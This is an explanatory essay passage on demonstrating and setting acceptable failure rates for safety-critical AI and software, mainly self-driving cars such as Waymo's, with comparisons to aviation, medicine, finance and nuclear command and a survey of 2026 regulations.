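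In 1980, officers doubted the alarm because they could see for themselves that the sensors showed nothing. An AI that combined every reading into one estimate, such as a 98% chance of attack, could hide that contradiction. Designers could show the raw readings beside the estimate, but the satellite and radar data would also have to reach the screen without passing through the AI.

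## How low a failure rate can be shown to be

Barrett and colleagues could estimate the risk of accidental nuclear war only very roughly, partly because no such war has happened. Any system that rarely fails has a milder form of this problem. Its true failure rate depends on the system and the conditions of use, but how low a rate the evidence can support also depends on how long the system has been observed. Even if a new self-driving car were safer than every human driver, nobody could know that after its first thousand miles.

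### The rule of three

Suppose a system has the same small chance p of failing on each trial, such as a mile or a patient, and that the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−pn)

A high failure rate makes a long clean record unlikely. At 95% confidence, we can rule out any rate that would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. The cut-off is where e^(−pn) = 0.05, which gives pn = ln 20, or about 3. So after n trials without a failure,

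p ≤ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives an upper limit on the failure rate, and the true rate may be far lower. In Utah, for example, 250 reviewed prescriptions without a dangerous mistake would show only that the AI's rate of such mistakes is below about 1 in 83.

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of RAND applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*. Americans had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its cars' rate is no higher, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years.

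That is the easiest version of the question, because it assumes no deaths and requires only that the car be at least as safe as human drivers. The table gives the miles needed for harder versions and for less serious events.

| What the company wants to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than people's, if no failures occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
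| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% below people's, with an 80% chance of success | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Small improvements are the hardest to prove. If the car caused only 5% fewer deaths than human drivers, the 11 billion miles in the last row would rise to 215 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release.

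### Has Waymo driven far enough?

Waymo had logged 271.3 million driverless miles to June 2026, just short of 275 million. The total was 170.7 million at the end of 2025 (Jang, 2026, *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*). At that pace of nearly four million miles a week, the fleet would have passed 275 million in early July.

The ceiling on the death rate depends on the number of deaths as well as the distance driven. Waymo does not publish a separate figure for fatal crashes, because it says it has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison. It includes them among crashes with a "serious injury or worse", of which it has had three, so the number of fatal crashes over that distance should be between zero and three. The table shows the ceiling for each possibility, assuming one death per fatal crash.

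| Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | Highest rate consistent with the record, per 100 million miles | Total miles needed to bring it down to 1.09 with no more deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 275 million |
| 1 | 1.75 | 435 million |
| 2 | 2.32 | 578 million |
| 3 | 2.86 | 711 million |

A safe fleet can easily fail this test. If Waymo's cars were five times safer than human drivers, they would have about a 45% chance of at least one death over this distance, and a single death raises the ceiling to 1.75. At 578 million miles, the fleet could have two deaths and still pass, and cars that were five times safer would have about an 87% chance of passing. Waymo would reach that distance around the end of 2027. Kalra and Paddock's figures run to billions of miles because they assumed a small improvement. A large improvement can be shown in fewer miles, but only after thousands of cars are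 already carrying passengers.

The human rate of 1.09 is also a rough benchmark. It covers every kind of road and vehicle in the United States, including motorcycles, while Waymo has driven mainly on city streets. The rate changes over time too, and was 1.73 in 1994.

Pooling all the miles also hides differences between places. About 89% of them come from Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. Atlanta accounts for only 8.6 million, and even with no deaths there, the rule of three gives a ceiling of about 35 deaths per 100 million miles, or 32 times the human rate. Nobody thinks the cars are that dangerous in Atlanta, but only because of their record elsewhere, which applies to Atlanta only as far as it resembles the other cities.

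### Rates too low to test

Critical aircraft systems have a much stricter target, fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. That is roughly 270 times lower than the death rate for human drivers, which is about one per 3.7 million hours at 25 mph. The target is not excessive, because even at that rate, as *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

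A billion hours is about 114,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini show that someone with no prior knowledge of a system, who has watched it run for a time t₀ without failing, should give it this chance of running for a further time t:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for t₀ hours without failing has a 50% chance of running another t₀ hours without failing, so even odds of lasting another billion hours require a billion failure-free hours already observed. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one per billion hours, the rule of three requires three billion failure-free hours.

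Testing many copies of a system at once shortens the wait for a failure. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see one failure if they ran a single unit, and 114 years if they ran 10,000. Butler and Finelli doubted that anyone could afford to test more than ten.

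Some software can be tested much faster than it runs in normal use. Flight controls already handle ten or more inputs a second, so speeding up their tests saves little time. But if a system received one input an hour and engineers could test ten a second, Butler and Finelli calculate that the 1.14 million years would shrink to about 32. Software that reads scans is closer to this second case, since a computer can work through stored scans quickly, but it is hard to get enough scans for which somebody knows the right answer.

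Repairing the system during the test does not help enough. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from a military-style command and control program, each failure was followed by a repair. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the program's expected time to its next failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times, probably because the repairs had removed the most frequent faults first. Butler and Finelli extended the trend from a different program and found that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

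Engineers have also tried to get around the limit by combining parts. If three separately written programs vote on each answer, the system fails only when at least two are wrong together. If each fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two would coincide about three times in ten billion hours. But separate teams tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, 27 versions of a program were run on a million test cases and failed together far more often than independence would predict. Testing for independence at very low failure rates would also take too long. If coincident failures happened once in ten million hours, a test lasting 100 years would probably not reveal any.

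### Counting lesser crashes

Crashes are far more common than deaths, so a company could measure crashes and infer the risk of death. Bishop proposed this in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?* (2016), a reply to Kalra and Paddock. He calculated that a test of 100 cars could show within a year, over about a million miles, that they crash no more often than human drivers. Seat belts and airbags would still stop most crashes from becoming fatal.

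This assumes that the same share of crashes will be fatal when software drives. Waymo's figures suggest that the share can change. In its human baseline, about 6% of injury crashes involve a serious injury or death, compared with under 2% for its own cars. Estimating serious crashes from injury crashes would therefore have underestimated Waymo's advantage. Another company's cars could have a higher share than human drivers, for example if they avoided bumps in car parks but occasionally failed to detect a pedestrian at 40 mph. The share has to be measured from the cars themselves, which requires some serious crashes to have happened.

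### Making rare events common in simulation

Liu's group at Michigan sped up testing by filling virtual traffic with dangerous moments. To turn the results into a failure rate, engineers have to correct for how often they staged each event:

crash rate = sum over situations of (how often each occurs on the road × how often the car crashes in it)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a child runs into the road once per 100,000 miles. A simulator stages this 10,000 times and the car hits the child twice. The estimated rate is then one such crash per 500 million miles. Observing 10,000 real cases would take a billion miles of driving.

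The estimate is accurate only if both parts of the product are. If children run out ten times as often as assumed, the true rate is ten times the estimate. The virtual child must also look and move enough like a real one. Most importantly, the sum leaves out any situation missing from the simulator, so the method cannot measure the risk from situations that nobody has thought of.

Waymo reports simulating fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona, with its software replacing one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the software would prevent many of the deaths people cause, but it doesn't show whether the software would cause deaths that human drivers wouldn't, because the sample includes only crashes that human drivers had.

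### Using earlier evidence

Bayesian methods start with a belief about the failure rate and adjust it as evidence comes in. In a simple version of Littlewood and Strigini's formula, the belief counts as b hours of running without failure. After t₀ hours of actual testing without a failure, the system has even odds of lasting another

b + t₀ hours

Suppose an engineer needs to show that a system's time to failure is a million hours but can test it for only 1,000. The calculation is valid, but the other 999,000 hours must come from what the engineer believed about the system before the test.

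A belief that strong needs its own evidence, such as the record of similar products. If a company's development method has succeeded n times out of n, and nothing else is known about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance of success next time at

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

After ten successes, there is still a one in 12 chance that the next product will miss its target.

Jang uses Bayesian methods for a more modest purpose, to help insurers set prices when a robotaxi company enters a new city. The model uses data on 648 Waymo crashes over 116 million miles in four cities. Each city's estimate combines the average for all four with the city's own record, which gets a weight of only 12% to 46%. This predicted crashes better than treating every city separately. For cities with no record, the usual starting assumptions gave ranges that spanned several orders of magnitude, so Jang chose narrower assumptions.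 The final forecasts are therefore precise partly because of that choice, not just because of the crash data.

### Extrapolating from the worst cases seen

With a language model, a developer can estimate how likely a prompt is to produce a harmful answer even if it has never done so. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) found that the highest of these probabilities rises predictably as the number of prompts grows. For example, the worst of 100 prompts might have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the worst of 1,000 a one-in-100,000 chance, and the worst of 10,000 a one-in-10,000 chance. If the trend continues, the worst of a million prompts will have a one-in-100 chance, which the developer can estimate from the first 10,000 prompts, perhaps without seeing any harmful answers.

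Their forecasts worked for up to 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested. This is a large improvement on the rule of three, which gives no information about the shape of the tail. But the forecasts depend on the trend continuing beyond the test and on users writing the same kinds of prompts as the testers. Someone trying to cause harm would search for unusual inputs, as the Go attackers did.

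Engineers could try something similar with cars by recording how close each one comes to hitting something. This would work for a car that brakes slightly too late, since its near misses would get closer and closer to a crash, but not for one that fails to see a pedestrian at all, which may crash without a series of near misses first.

### Safety cases

No single method is enough, so developers often combine several in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case must begin with an explicit claim because no system is dependable in every respect and under all conditions, according to the National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007). Smaller claims support the main one, and each needs evidence. Under UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, the evidence can include design decisions, risk assessments and test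 results, according to the National Academies.

For conventional software, some of that evidence can be mathematical proof. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a proof may contain mistakes, and that it applies to a description of the system and its surroundings that may not match reality. The National Academies report that the available proof methods do not scale to large neural networks, so developers have to fall back on testing. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that the industrial standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most critical software, but also states that such testing can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

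A safety case can also be wrong. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, stress that experts can rarely be certain of a reliability claim. Suppose an expert is 99% sure that an emergency shutdown system fails at most once in a million uses. In the worst case, the system fails every time if the expert is wrong, so the overall chance of failure on any one use is about 1%, or 10,000 times the claimed rate. A test of a few hundred uses would rule out that case, but the example shows that doubt about the argument can easily matter more than the failure rate it claims.

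Waymo uses a safety case to decide whether each new version of its software is ready, and later checks the approval process against crash data. This is a reasonable answer to the objection that its mileage mixes many versions. The combined record is evidence that the process has usually approved safe software, though it does not show that today's software is safe. When the record is used to judge the process, the sample size is the number of versions approved, which is far smaller than the number of miles.

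### What an update does to the evidence

Strictly, all the evidence gathered before an update is about software no longer in use. Jang calls each release a discontinuous change in risk. At Waymo's recent pace, a release that stays in service for a month covers about 17 million miles. If no deaths occur, the rule of three puts the upper limit at about 18 deaths per 100 million miles, or 16 times the human rate.

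Discarding all the earlier miles is too strict, because most of the software stays the same and engineers test it again before release. What matters is the chance that the update has added a serious fault:

new rate ≈ old rate + (chance of a new fault × how often that fault causes harm)

Suppose an update has a one-in-1,000 chance of adding a fault that kills someone once per million miles. On average, this adds 0.1 deaths per 100 million miles, about a tenth of the human rate. But it would be hard for a company to show that the chance is so low. After 50 updates without a serious fault, the chance that the next one adds such a fault is one in 52 under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, which would add an average of 1.9 deaths per 100 million miles. Testing before release has to make up the difference. Waymo's record with updates is also not free of serious faults, since one update set off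 the school-bus fault.

This also applies when the update repairs an edge case. Littlewood and Strigini note that a bad repair can do unlimited damage, and that running the software for a long time afterwards seems to be the only way to become confident in a repair. A repair that prevents one death per ten billion miles lowers the death rate by 0.01 per 100 million miles. In the example, even with the optimistic one-in-1,000 risk of a new fault, the expected harm is at first ten times that benefit. Near the heavy-tail ceiling, most of the remaining repairs would have benefits this small.

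How quickly new driving restores confidence after an update depends on how often a fault kills. A fault that kills once per million miles has only about a 2% chance of causing no deaths in four million miles, which Waymo's fleet drives in roughly a week. If the fault appeared, the company could withdraw the update, so a small repair might still be worthwhile in the long run. A fault that kills once per 50 million miles would also make the cars more dangerous than people, but ruling it out would take about nine months. In medicine, where failures are often discovered late, it could take much longer.

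A company could avoid the problem by leaving its software unchanged until it had enough evidence. At Waymo's pace, driving 275 million miles on one version would take about 16 months, during which the company could not fix any faults it found.

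## What failure rate is acceptable

Testing can show that a system's failure rate is probably below some limit, but not what the limit should be. Engineers and regulators use several standards to set the limit, and a system can meet one but fail another.

### A fixed number

The simplest standard is a numerical target that applies regardless of what the system replaces. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Uncertainty and Risk* (Zamalloa-Chion, 2025) collects such targets from many fields, and the table lists some of them. IEC 61508 covers industrial safety equipment and has safety integrity levels from 1 (least strict) to 4. ISO 26262 covers cars.

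| Standard | Event | Highest acceptable rate | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| US aviation guidance | Catastrophic failure, normally loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | Flight hour |
| US nuclear reactors | Damage to the core | 1 in 10,000 | Year |
| US nuclear reactors | Large release of radioactivity | 1 in 100,000 | Year |
| French and Russian reactors | Damage to the core | 1 in 100,000 | Year |
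| French and Russian reactors | Large release of radioactivity | 1 in 10 million | Year |
| IEC 61508, level 4, constant use | Dangerous failure | 1 in 100 million | Hour |
| IEC 61508, level 4, used at most once a year | Failure to work when needed | 1 in 10,000 | Demand |
| IEC 61508, level 1, used at most once a year | Failure to work when needed | 1 in 10 | Demand |
| ISO 26262, strictest class | Random hardware failure, such as loss of all wheel brakes | 1 in 100 million | Hour |

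At 25 mph, the death rate per hour of human driving is about 27 times the failure rate allowed for a car's brakes. The brake limit covers only random hardware failures, so a robotaxi that meets it is not necessarily 27 times safer than a human driver. Its software can still drive into a closed lane when the hardware is working perfectly.

We also learn little about total harm from a fixed target unless we know how many systems are in use. If 400 reactors each had a one-in-10,000 chance of core damage a year, there would be one such accident about every 25 years. At the French and Russian limit, there would be one about every 250 years.

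Nobody applies IEC 61508 to eye tests, but the diabetic eye test shows the limits of a fixed failure rate. The test missed about 13% of diseased patients, so if we count each miss as a failure to work when needed, it falls short of even level 1. Yet it could find far more disease than current care does, so a regulator who insisted on level 1 would keep the worse system. A fixed limit therefore makes most sense when people could do without the system, or when a single failure would be so terrible that improving on current practice would not excuse it.

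### As low as reasonably practicable

The main British safety standard is that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Autonomous Vehicles?* (Koopman, 2023) summarises it as reducing every identified risk unless the cost is extreme.

Under ALARP, Waymo would probably have to require a second opinion before a remote assistant sends a car past a possible school bus, however good the company's overall record. A strength of this standard is that companies must make easy fixes even when their average failure rate is low.

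ALARP works less well for a self-driving car that has reached its heavy-tail ceiling at twice the human death rate. Each remaining repair would be expensive and prevent almost nothing, so the company could argue that it had already done everything practicable. ALARP therefore needs to be combined with an upper limit on risk. US dam guidelines set numerical limits, but Zamalloa-Chion notes that ALARP now also applies to a dam whatever its level of risk.

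The United States and the European Union mostly require cars to be free of unreasonable risk, according to *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024). In practice, US regulators look for a specific defect and have the company repair it. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman imagines a city where every car drives as well as an average 18-year-old. The roads would become more dangerous, but investigators might find no specific defect that would justify a recall.

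### No worse than the system replaced

A new system can also be acceptable if it is at least as good as the one it replaces. Koopman and Widen show why it is hard to choose the right comparison. In their example, self-driving cars cause 10% fewer deaths than ordinary traffic, but only because they all have automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack. Even fewer people would die if humans drove the same new cars, so comparing self-driving cars with ordinary traffic hides the harm done by the self-driving software.

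Koopman and Widen cite an analysis estimating that early users of one automated driving feature had 11% more crashes with it on than off. The right comparison depends on the choice someone faces. A passenger who would otherwise take an old taxi is safer in the self-driving car, while someone who has already bought the car would be safer driving it themselves.

A robotaxi ride may also replace a bus trip. According to Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar*, drivers die at ten times the rate of public transport passengers. By that figure, a robotaxi five times safer than an ordinary car would still be twice as dangerous as public transport.

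Cheap rides could also increase total travel. If robotaxis killed 20% fewer people per mile but people travelled 30% more, deaths would rise by 4% (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04). Koopman therefore prefers to count deaths per head of population. That measure is also biased, because it leaves out the benefit of the extra journeys, some of which are especially important to people who cannot drive.

### Safer than which driver?

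"Safer than a human" is a special case of the same standard, and its meaning depends on which human is meant. Americans had 1.10 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2019, and Koopman reports that alcohol was a factor in 28% of fatal crashes. If drunk drivers cover few of the miles, the rate for everyone else is about 0.79. The rate varies even more between states, and was 0.51 in Massachusetts and 1.73 in South Carolina. A car with 0.9 deaths per 100 million miles would therefore be safer than the average American driver, but less safe than the average sober driver or the average Massachusetts driver.

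The UK has chosen a stricter standard than the average driver. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires ministers to write safety principles that aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make Britain's roads safer with these vehicles than without them.

The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), published in June, proposes holding automated vehicles to the standard of a careful and competent driver, and no higher. The draft sets no numerical target, because early fleets will be too small to show whether they meet one and crash statistics become available only after a vehicle is on the road. It instead lists ten principles, such as anticipating hazards and obeying traffic law. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete benchmark for automated lane keeping, a driver good enough to enter the training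 programme for driving examiners.

A careful driver waits for a stopped school bus, so judging behaviour would catch Waymo's school-bus failures, which its crash rate did not reveal. But the department also assumes that vehicles that behave like careful drivers will be as safe as careful drivers, which can be false for trained software. An examiner who sees a learner stop for a pedestrian in a dark coat can assume that the learner would also stop for one in a yellow raincoat. Trained software might stop for the first and not the second, so a car might pass every behavioural test and still have a dangerous rare fault.

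### The case for early use

In 2017, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND argued in *The Enemy of Good* that waiting for nearly perfect self-driving cars would lead to more deaths. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of their scenarios for the United States.

In the early scenario, self-driving cars go on sale in 2020, when they are 10% safer than the average driver. They improve with use until they are about 90% safer in 2035, and after 40 years they cover 80% of all miles. By 2070, they save 1.1 million lives. In the late scenario, regulators require near perfection, so the cars arrive in 2040. People adopt them faster, so the cars cover 80% of miles after 30 years, but they save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

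Kalra and Groves tried 500 scenarios with different assumptions about the adoption and improvement of self-driving cars and about ordinary cars. Introducing self-driving cars early saved more lives than waiting in most scenarios in the short term, and in all of them in the long term.

Nearly all of the 1.1 million lives depend on the cars improving. Each mile in a car that is 10% safer saves a ninth as many lives as a mile in a car that is 90% safer. If the early cars never improved, they would save very roughly 125,000 lives by 2070, far fewer than the cars introduced later.

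That comparison understates the benefits of early use, though, because it assumes that cars improve only while they are kept off the road. If repairs could no longer make the cars safer, waiting would help only if developers used the time to build a different kind of system. Someone who thinks that handling rare exceptions requires general intelligence might accept that reason to wait. Someone who thinks that no system will ever do better has to choose between self-driving cars that are 10% safer and none at all, and the 10% safer cars would still save lives.

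The scenarios also start with cars that are already safer than people, so they don't support releasing less safe ones. Kalra did not want regulators to approve cars as soon as they became safer than the average driver. She thought a backlash after a bad crash could halt the industry and lead to the most deaths, so the right safety threshold was probably somewhere between slightly better than the average driver and nearly perfect. RAND discloses that her husband co-founded the self-driving company Nuro and states that he had no influence on the work.

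### Replies to the case for early use

One reply is that total deaths can fall while risk moves onto people who never chose it. Koopman imagines robotaxis in which wealthy passengers never die but pedestrians face triple the danger, and total deaths could still fall. A European Commission report that Koopman and Widen discuss recommends that no category of road user face a higher risk, and the British draft contains a similar principle.

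Pedestrians don't choose to share the road with drunk drivers either, so the objection holds only if self-driving cars raise pedestrians' own risk. Waymo's cars seem to have lowered it. The Department for Transport cites the company's claim of 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 82% fewer with cyclists, over 56.7 million miles. A smaller group, such as children getting off school buses, could still be at greater risk without it showing in these figures.

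Another reply is that a lower death rate may still be unacceptable if the failures are reproducible. Koopman asks us to imagine that all US cars become self-driving and annual road deaths fall from about 40,000 to 10,000, but every victim is a child on a school-zone crossing, hit by a speeding car that has run a red light. He expects the public to reject this and thinks they would have good reason to.

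The example is powerful, but banning the cars would mean going back to 40,000 deaths. A better response is to require the company to make its cars stop at red lights, which should be possible once everyone knows the pattern. The reply therefore supports a duty to repair known failures more strongly than it supports a ban. The choice is hard only if the company can't repair the failure, and then a restriction, such as keeping the cars out of school zones, might preserve most of the benefit.

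Koopman and Widen also object that the law does not excuse a crime because the offender has saved lives. A driver with a perfect 40-year record is still guilty if he runs a red light drunk and causes a crash. They would hold the manufacturer responsible when its software drives in a way that would be negligent for a human driver. This is a persuasive argument about who should pay after a crash, but it doesn't settle whether the cars should be on the road. A company can be liable for each negligent crash and still run a service that makes people safer.

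A different objection is that failures can be correlated, which makes the average itself a less reliable guide. In 2019, US drivers covered about 3.3 trillion miles, or nine billion a day. If every car ran the same software and an update added a fault that killed someone once per million miles, about 9,000 people would die on the first day. Waymo's fleet drives fewer than 600,000 miles a day, so the same fault would probably kill no one or one person. A small fleet's excellent record therefore doesn't show how many people a faulty update could kill in a large fleet. Releasing each update to 1% of cars first would cut the first day's deaths to about 90, so wide use requires stricter control of updates as well as a low average failure rate.

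### How much safer do people want machines to be?

Koopman and Widen report a study by Liu, Yang and Xu (not the Liu at Michigan). It found that people might tolerate self-driving cars four to five times as safe as human drivers, but that broad acceptance would take a hundredfold improvement.

Waymo's reported figures fall between the two. A 95% reduction in serious-injury crashes is a factor of 20, and an 82% reduction in all injury crashes is a factor of about 5.6. People's stated demands are a poor measure of what they should accept, because holding out for a factor of 100 would mean rejecting a car that prevented 95% of serious-injury crashes. The demands are more useful for predicting the backlash Kalra feared.

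Koopman also wants a factor of 100, but for different reasons. A factor of ten allows for uncertainty about how the cars will perform, and another factor of ten allows for harm that shifts from one group to another. This margin is sensible for a new system with no record. It should shrink as evidence comes in, because a company can then measure its crash rate and each group's risk directly.

Public support also depends on how a standard is worded. Participants in six British workshops moderately supported the "careful and competent" standard, and supported it more once they understood that it required better driving than the average driver's. In an earlier government consultation, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it. Some opponents thought the standard was too low, while others doubted that self-driving cars could meet it.

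### How repair changes the answer

Whether developers can keep repairing a system matters most when it starts out worse than people. Suppose human drivers would cause 100 serious injuries a year in some area, and a self-driving service covering the same miles starts out causing 110.

If the service's injury rate falls by 30% a year, it causes 110 injuries in the first year and 77 in the second. The total is 187, compared with 200 for human drivers over the same two years. If repairs no longer lower the rate, the service causes 110 injuries every year, and its total stays above that of human drivers.

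More generally, if the rate falls by a fraction d each year, the service's total after n years is

110 × (1 − (1 − d)^n) / d

and it is ahead of human drivers once this is less than 100n.

| Annual fall in the failure rate | Year in which total harm drops below the human total |
|---|---|
| 30% | 2 |
| 10% | 3 |
| 5% | 5 |
| 2% | 11 |
| 1% | 21 |
| None | Never |

Even slow repair eventually pays off, provided it continues. A fast start guarantees nothing if progress stops at 105 injuries a year.

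The company must also show that its system needs to drive on public roads to improve. If it could make the same progress in simulation and on test tracks, it could wait a year and start at 77 injuries a year. People would then cause 100 injuries in the first year and the service 77 in the second, a total of 177 instead of 187. Deploying a system while it is still worse than people therefore requires evidence that repair works and that it works much better in use than in testing.

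Even with such evidence, ten extra people are injured in the first year, and they may not be the people who benefit later. Koopman said at MIT in 2023 that it was not justifiable to raise the risk to other road users just to get self-driving cars onto the road faster. That seems right when the risk is substantial and the promised improvement is only a forecast. It is less clearly right for a small trial that would quickly save many lives, but the company can usually put a safety driver in the car for such a trial.

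A regulator could allow early use on condition that the failure rate keeps falling, but it would need to choose a measure that shows the fall. A driverless service that covered 200 million miles a year and started 10% worse than roughly the US average for human drivers would have only two or three deaths in its first year, too few for the regulator to detect a 30% fall. It would also have about 184 injuries, and the regulator could detect a 30% fall in those, to 129. For the comparison to be valid, the service would have to keep driving in the same places and conditions.

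A ceiling on reliability would not be a reason to withdraw a system that is already much safer than people. But the remaining failures would be permanent, so regulators would have to decide whether each pattern of failure is acceptable indefinitely.

### What else the rate should depend on

Total harm depends on how often people use a system and what each failure does, as well as on the failure rate. If society will accept a yearly amount of harm L, the highest acceptable failure rate per use is

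p = L / (N × (1 − f) × s)

Here, N is the number of uses a year, f is the share of failures that the fallback catches, and s is the average harm from a failure it misses.

Suppose a medical system is used a million times a year, its fallback catches 90% of failures, and each uncaught failure has a one-in-100 chance of killing the patient. If the limit is one death a year, the system may fail once in 1,000 uses. If the fallback catches only half the failures, the acceptable failure rate drops to one in 5,000. If use grows tenfold and the fallback still catches 90%, it drops to one in 10,000. A failure rate that was acceptable in a pilot can therefore become unacceptable as use grows.

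A higher L is reasonable if the alternative is no care, because withholding the system also harms people. L should grow with N if wider use replaces more of a worse alternative, but not just because a product is popular. L should be lower when the people at risk did not choose the system and gain little from it.

Whether a failure can be reversed affects s. A wrong trade that an exchange can cancel within the hour costs far less than one that bankrupts a pension fund. Reversibility also affects how much anyone can learn, since a company that survives a mistake can fix the cause.

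The formula treats a thousand accidents that each kill one person the same as one accident that kills a thousand. Some dam guidelines do the same, since they allow a disaster that would kill ten times as many people only if it is ten times rarer. Averaging deaths this way doesn't work for nuclear war, because nobody would be able to compensate the victims and there might be no later years in which to make up for the loss. A one-in-a-million chance each year of a war that kills 100 million people averages 100 deaths a year, which might sound tolerable next to road deaths.

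| | Driving | Medicine | Finance | Nuclear command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of one failure | Usually minor, at worst several deaths | From nothing to a patient's death | From a small loss to a market crash | Possibly a nuclear war |
| Reversibility | None for deaths and many injuries | Sometimes, if doctors notice in time | Often, until losses spread | None |
| Fallback | Stopping, which is dangerous on some roads | A doctor, who may trust the system too much | Automatic limits and trading halts | Officers and separate sensors, with only minutes to act |
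| Who bears the loss | Passengers and bystanders | The patient | The firm at first, then the public | Everyone |
| Alternative | Human drivers | Doctors, or no care | Slower trading by people and simpler programs | The existing warning system |
| Scale of use | Potentially every car on one update | Many hospitals on one model | Many firms on similar models | Few alarms, but one error could be enough |
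| Most suitable standard | At least as safe as a careful driver, with no group worse off | Better than the care patients would otherwise get, in each high-risk group | Frequent errors tolerable if a hard limit caps each loss | No launch decision that depends on AI being right |

The acceptable failure rate for the same AI system can differ depending on its use. For example, more mistakes are acceptable with acne cream than with heart drugs.

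In finance, a firm can decide how many small, capped losses to accept, but regulators need to set a separate limit on the risk of a market crash. For nuclear command, "no worse than today" would be a poor standard even if someone could measure it, because today's risk may already be far too high.

### The rules in 2026

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless vehicles, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a summary by the law firm Bennett Jones, says the software must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Manufacturers need a safety case, an audited safety management system, and continued monitoring after release. The rules bind companies only in countries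 that adopt them into national law, which Canada has not yet done. The British government expects the UN regulation to come into force in early 2027.

The rules rely more on these processes than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to meeting records on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation. They therefore don't require a failure rate that nobody could demonstrate before release, but they leave much to the judgement of whoever reviews the safety case.

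In May, the UK proposed guidance asking manufacturers to explain how they determine and apply the "competent and careful" standard. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) shows that manufacturers could compare the car with a model of a reference driver or assess its behaviour. Two companies could therefore claim to meet the same standard after measuring different things.

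The UN rules also forbid systems that rely on changing themselves through learning while they drive. Engineers must instead make repairs through updates, which they can test first. This slows learning somewhat, but it seems sensible given how much harm a bad change could do across a whole fleet.

Britain cannot authorise vehicles under its 2024 act until both Houses of Parliament approve the safety principles. The consultation on the draft closed on 9 September 2026, and the government plans to put the final version to Parliament in 2027, according to the insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026). After that, ministers must report every year on how well the authorised vehicles meet the standard.

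In the United States, by contrast, manufacturers certify their own vehicles and need no federal approval before release, but regulators can demand a recall afterwards, according to Koopman and Widen (2024). Aviation is regulated more strictly. The National Academies explain that the Federal Aviation Administration generally gets involved early in the design of a safety system, while the car regulator more often gets involved near the end.

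The EU's AI Act sets general requirements for high-risk AI and a procedure for checking that products meet them. The Academies expected regulators to revise the rules and technical standards for each sector over several years. Medical regulators can already approve planned updates in advance, but the Financial Stability Board's practices for banks are only guidance, and the nuclear states have promised human control without defining it.

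The National Academies want manufacturers to show that a system is safe enough before it is widely used, instead of leaving regulators to investigate after accidents. They also suggest that independent boards review trials in advance, as such boards do for medical research on people. Under these proposals, a company that wanted to start with a poor failure rate and improve it would have to present its evidence to someone who could refuse permission.
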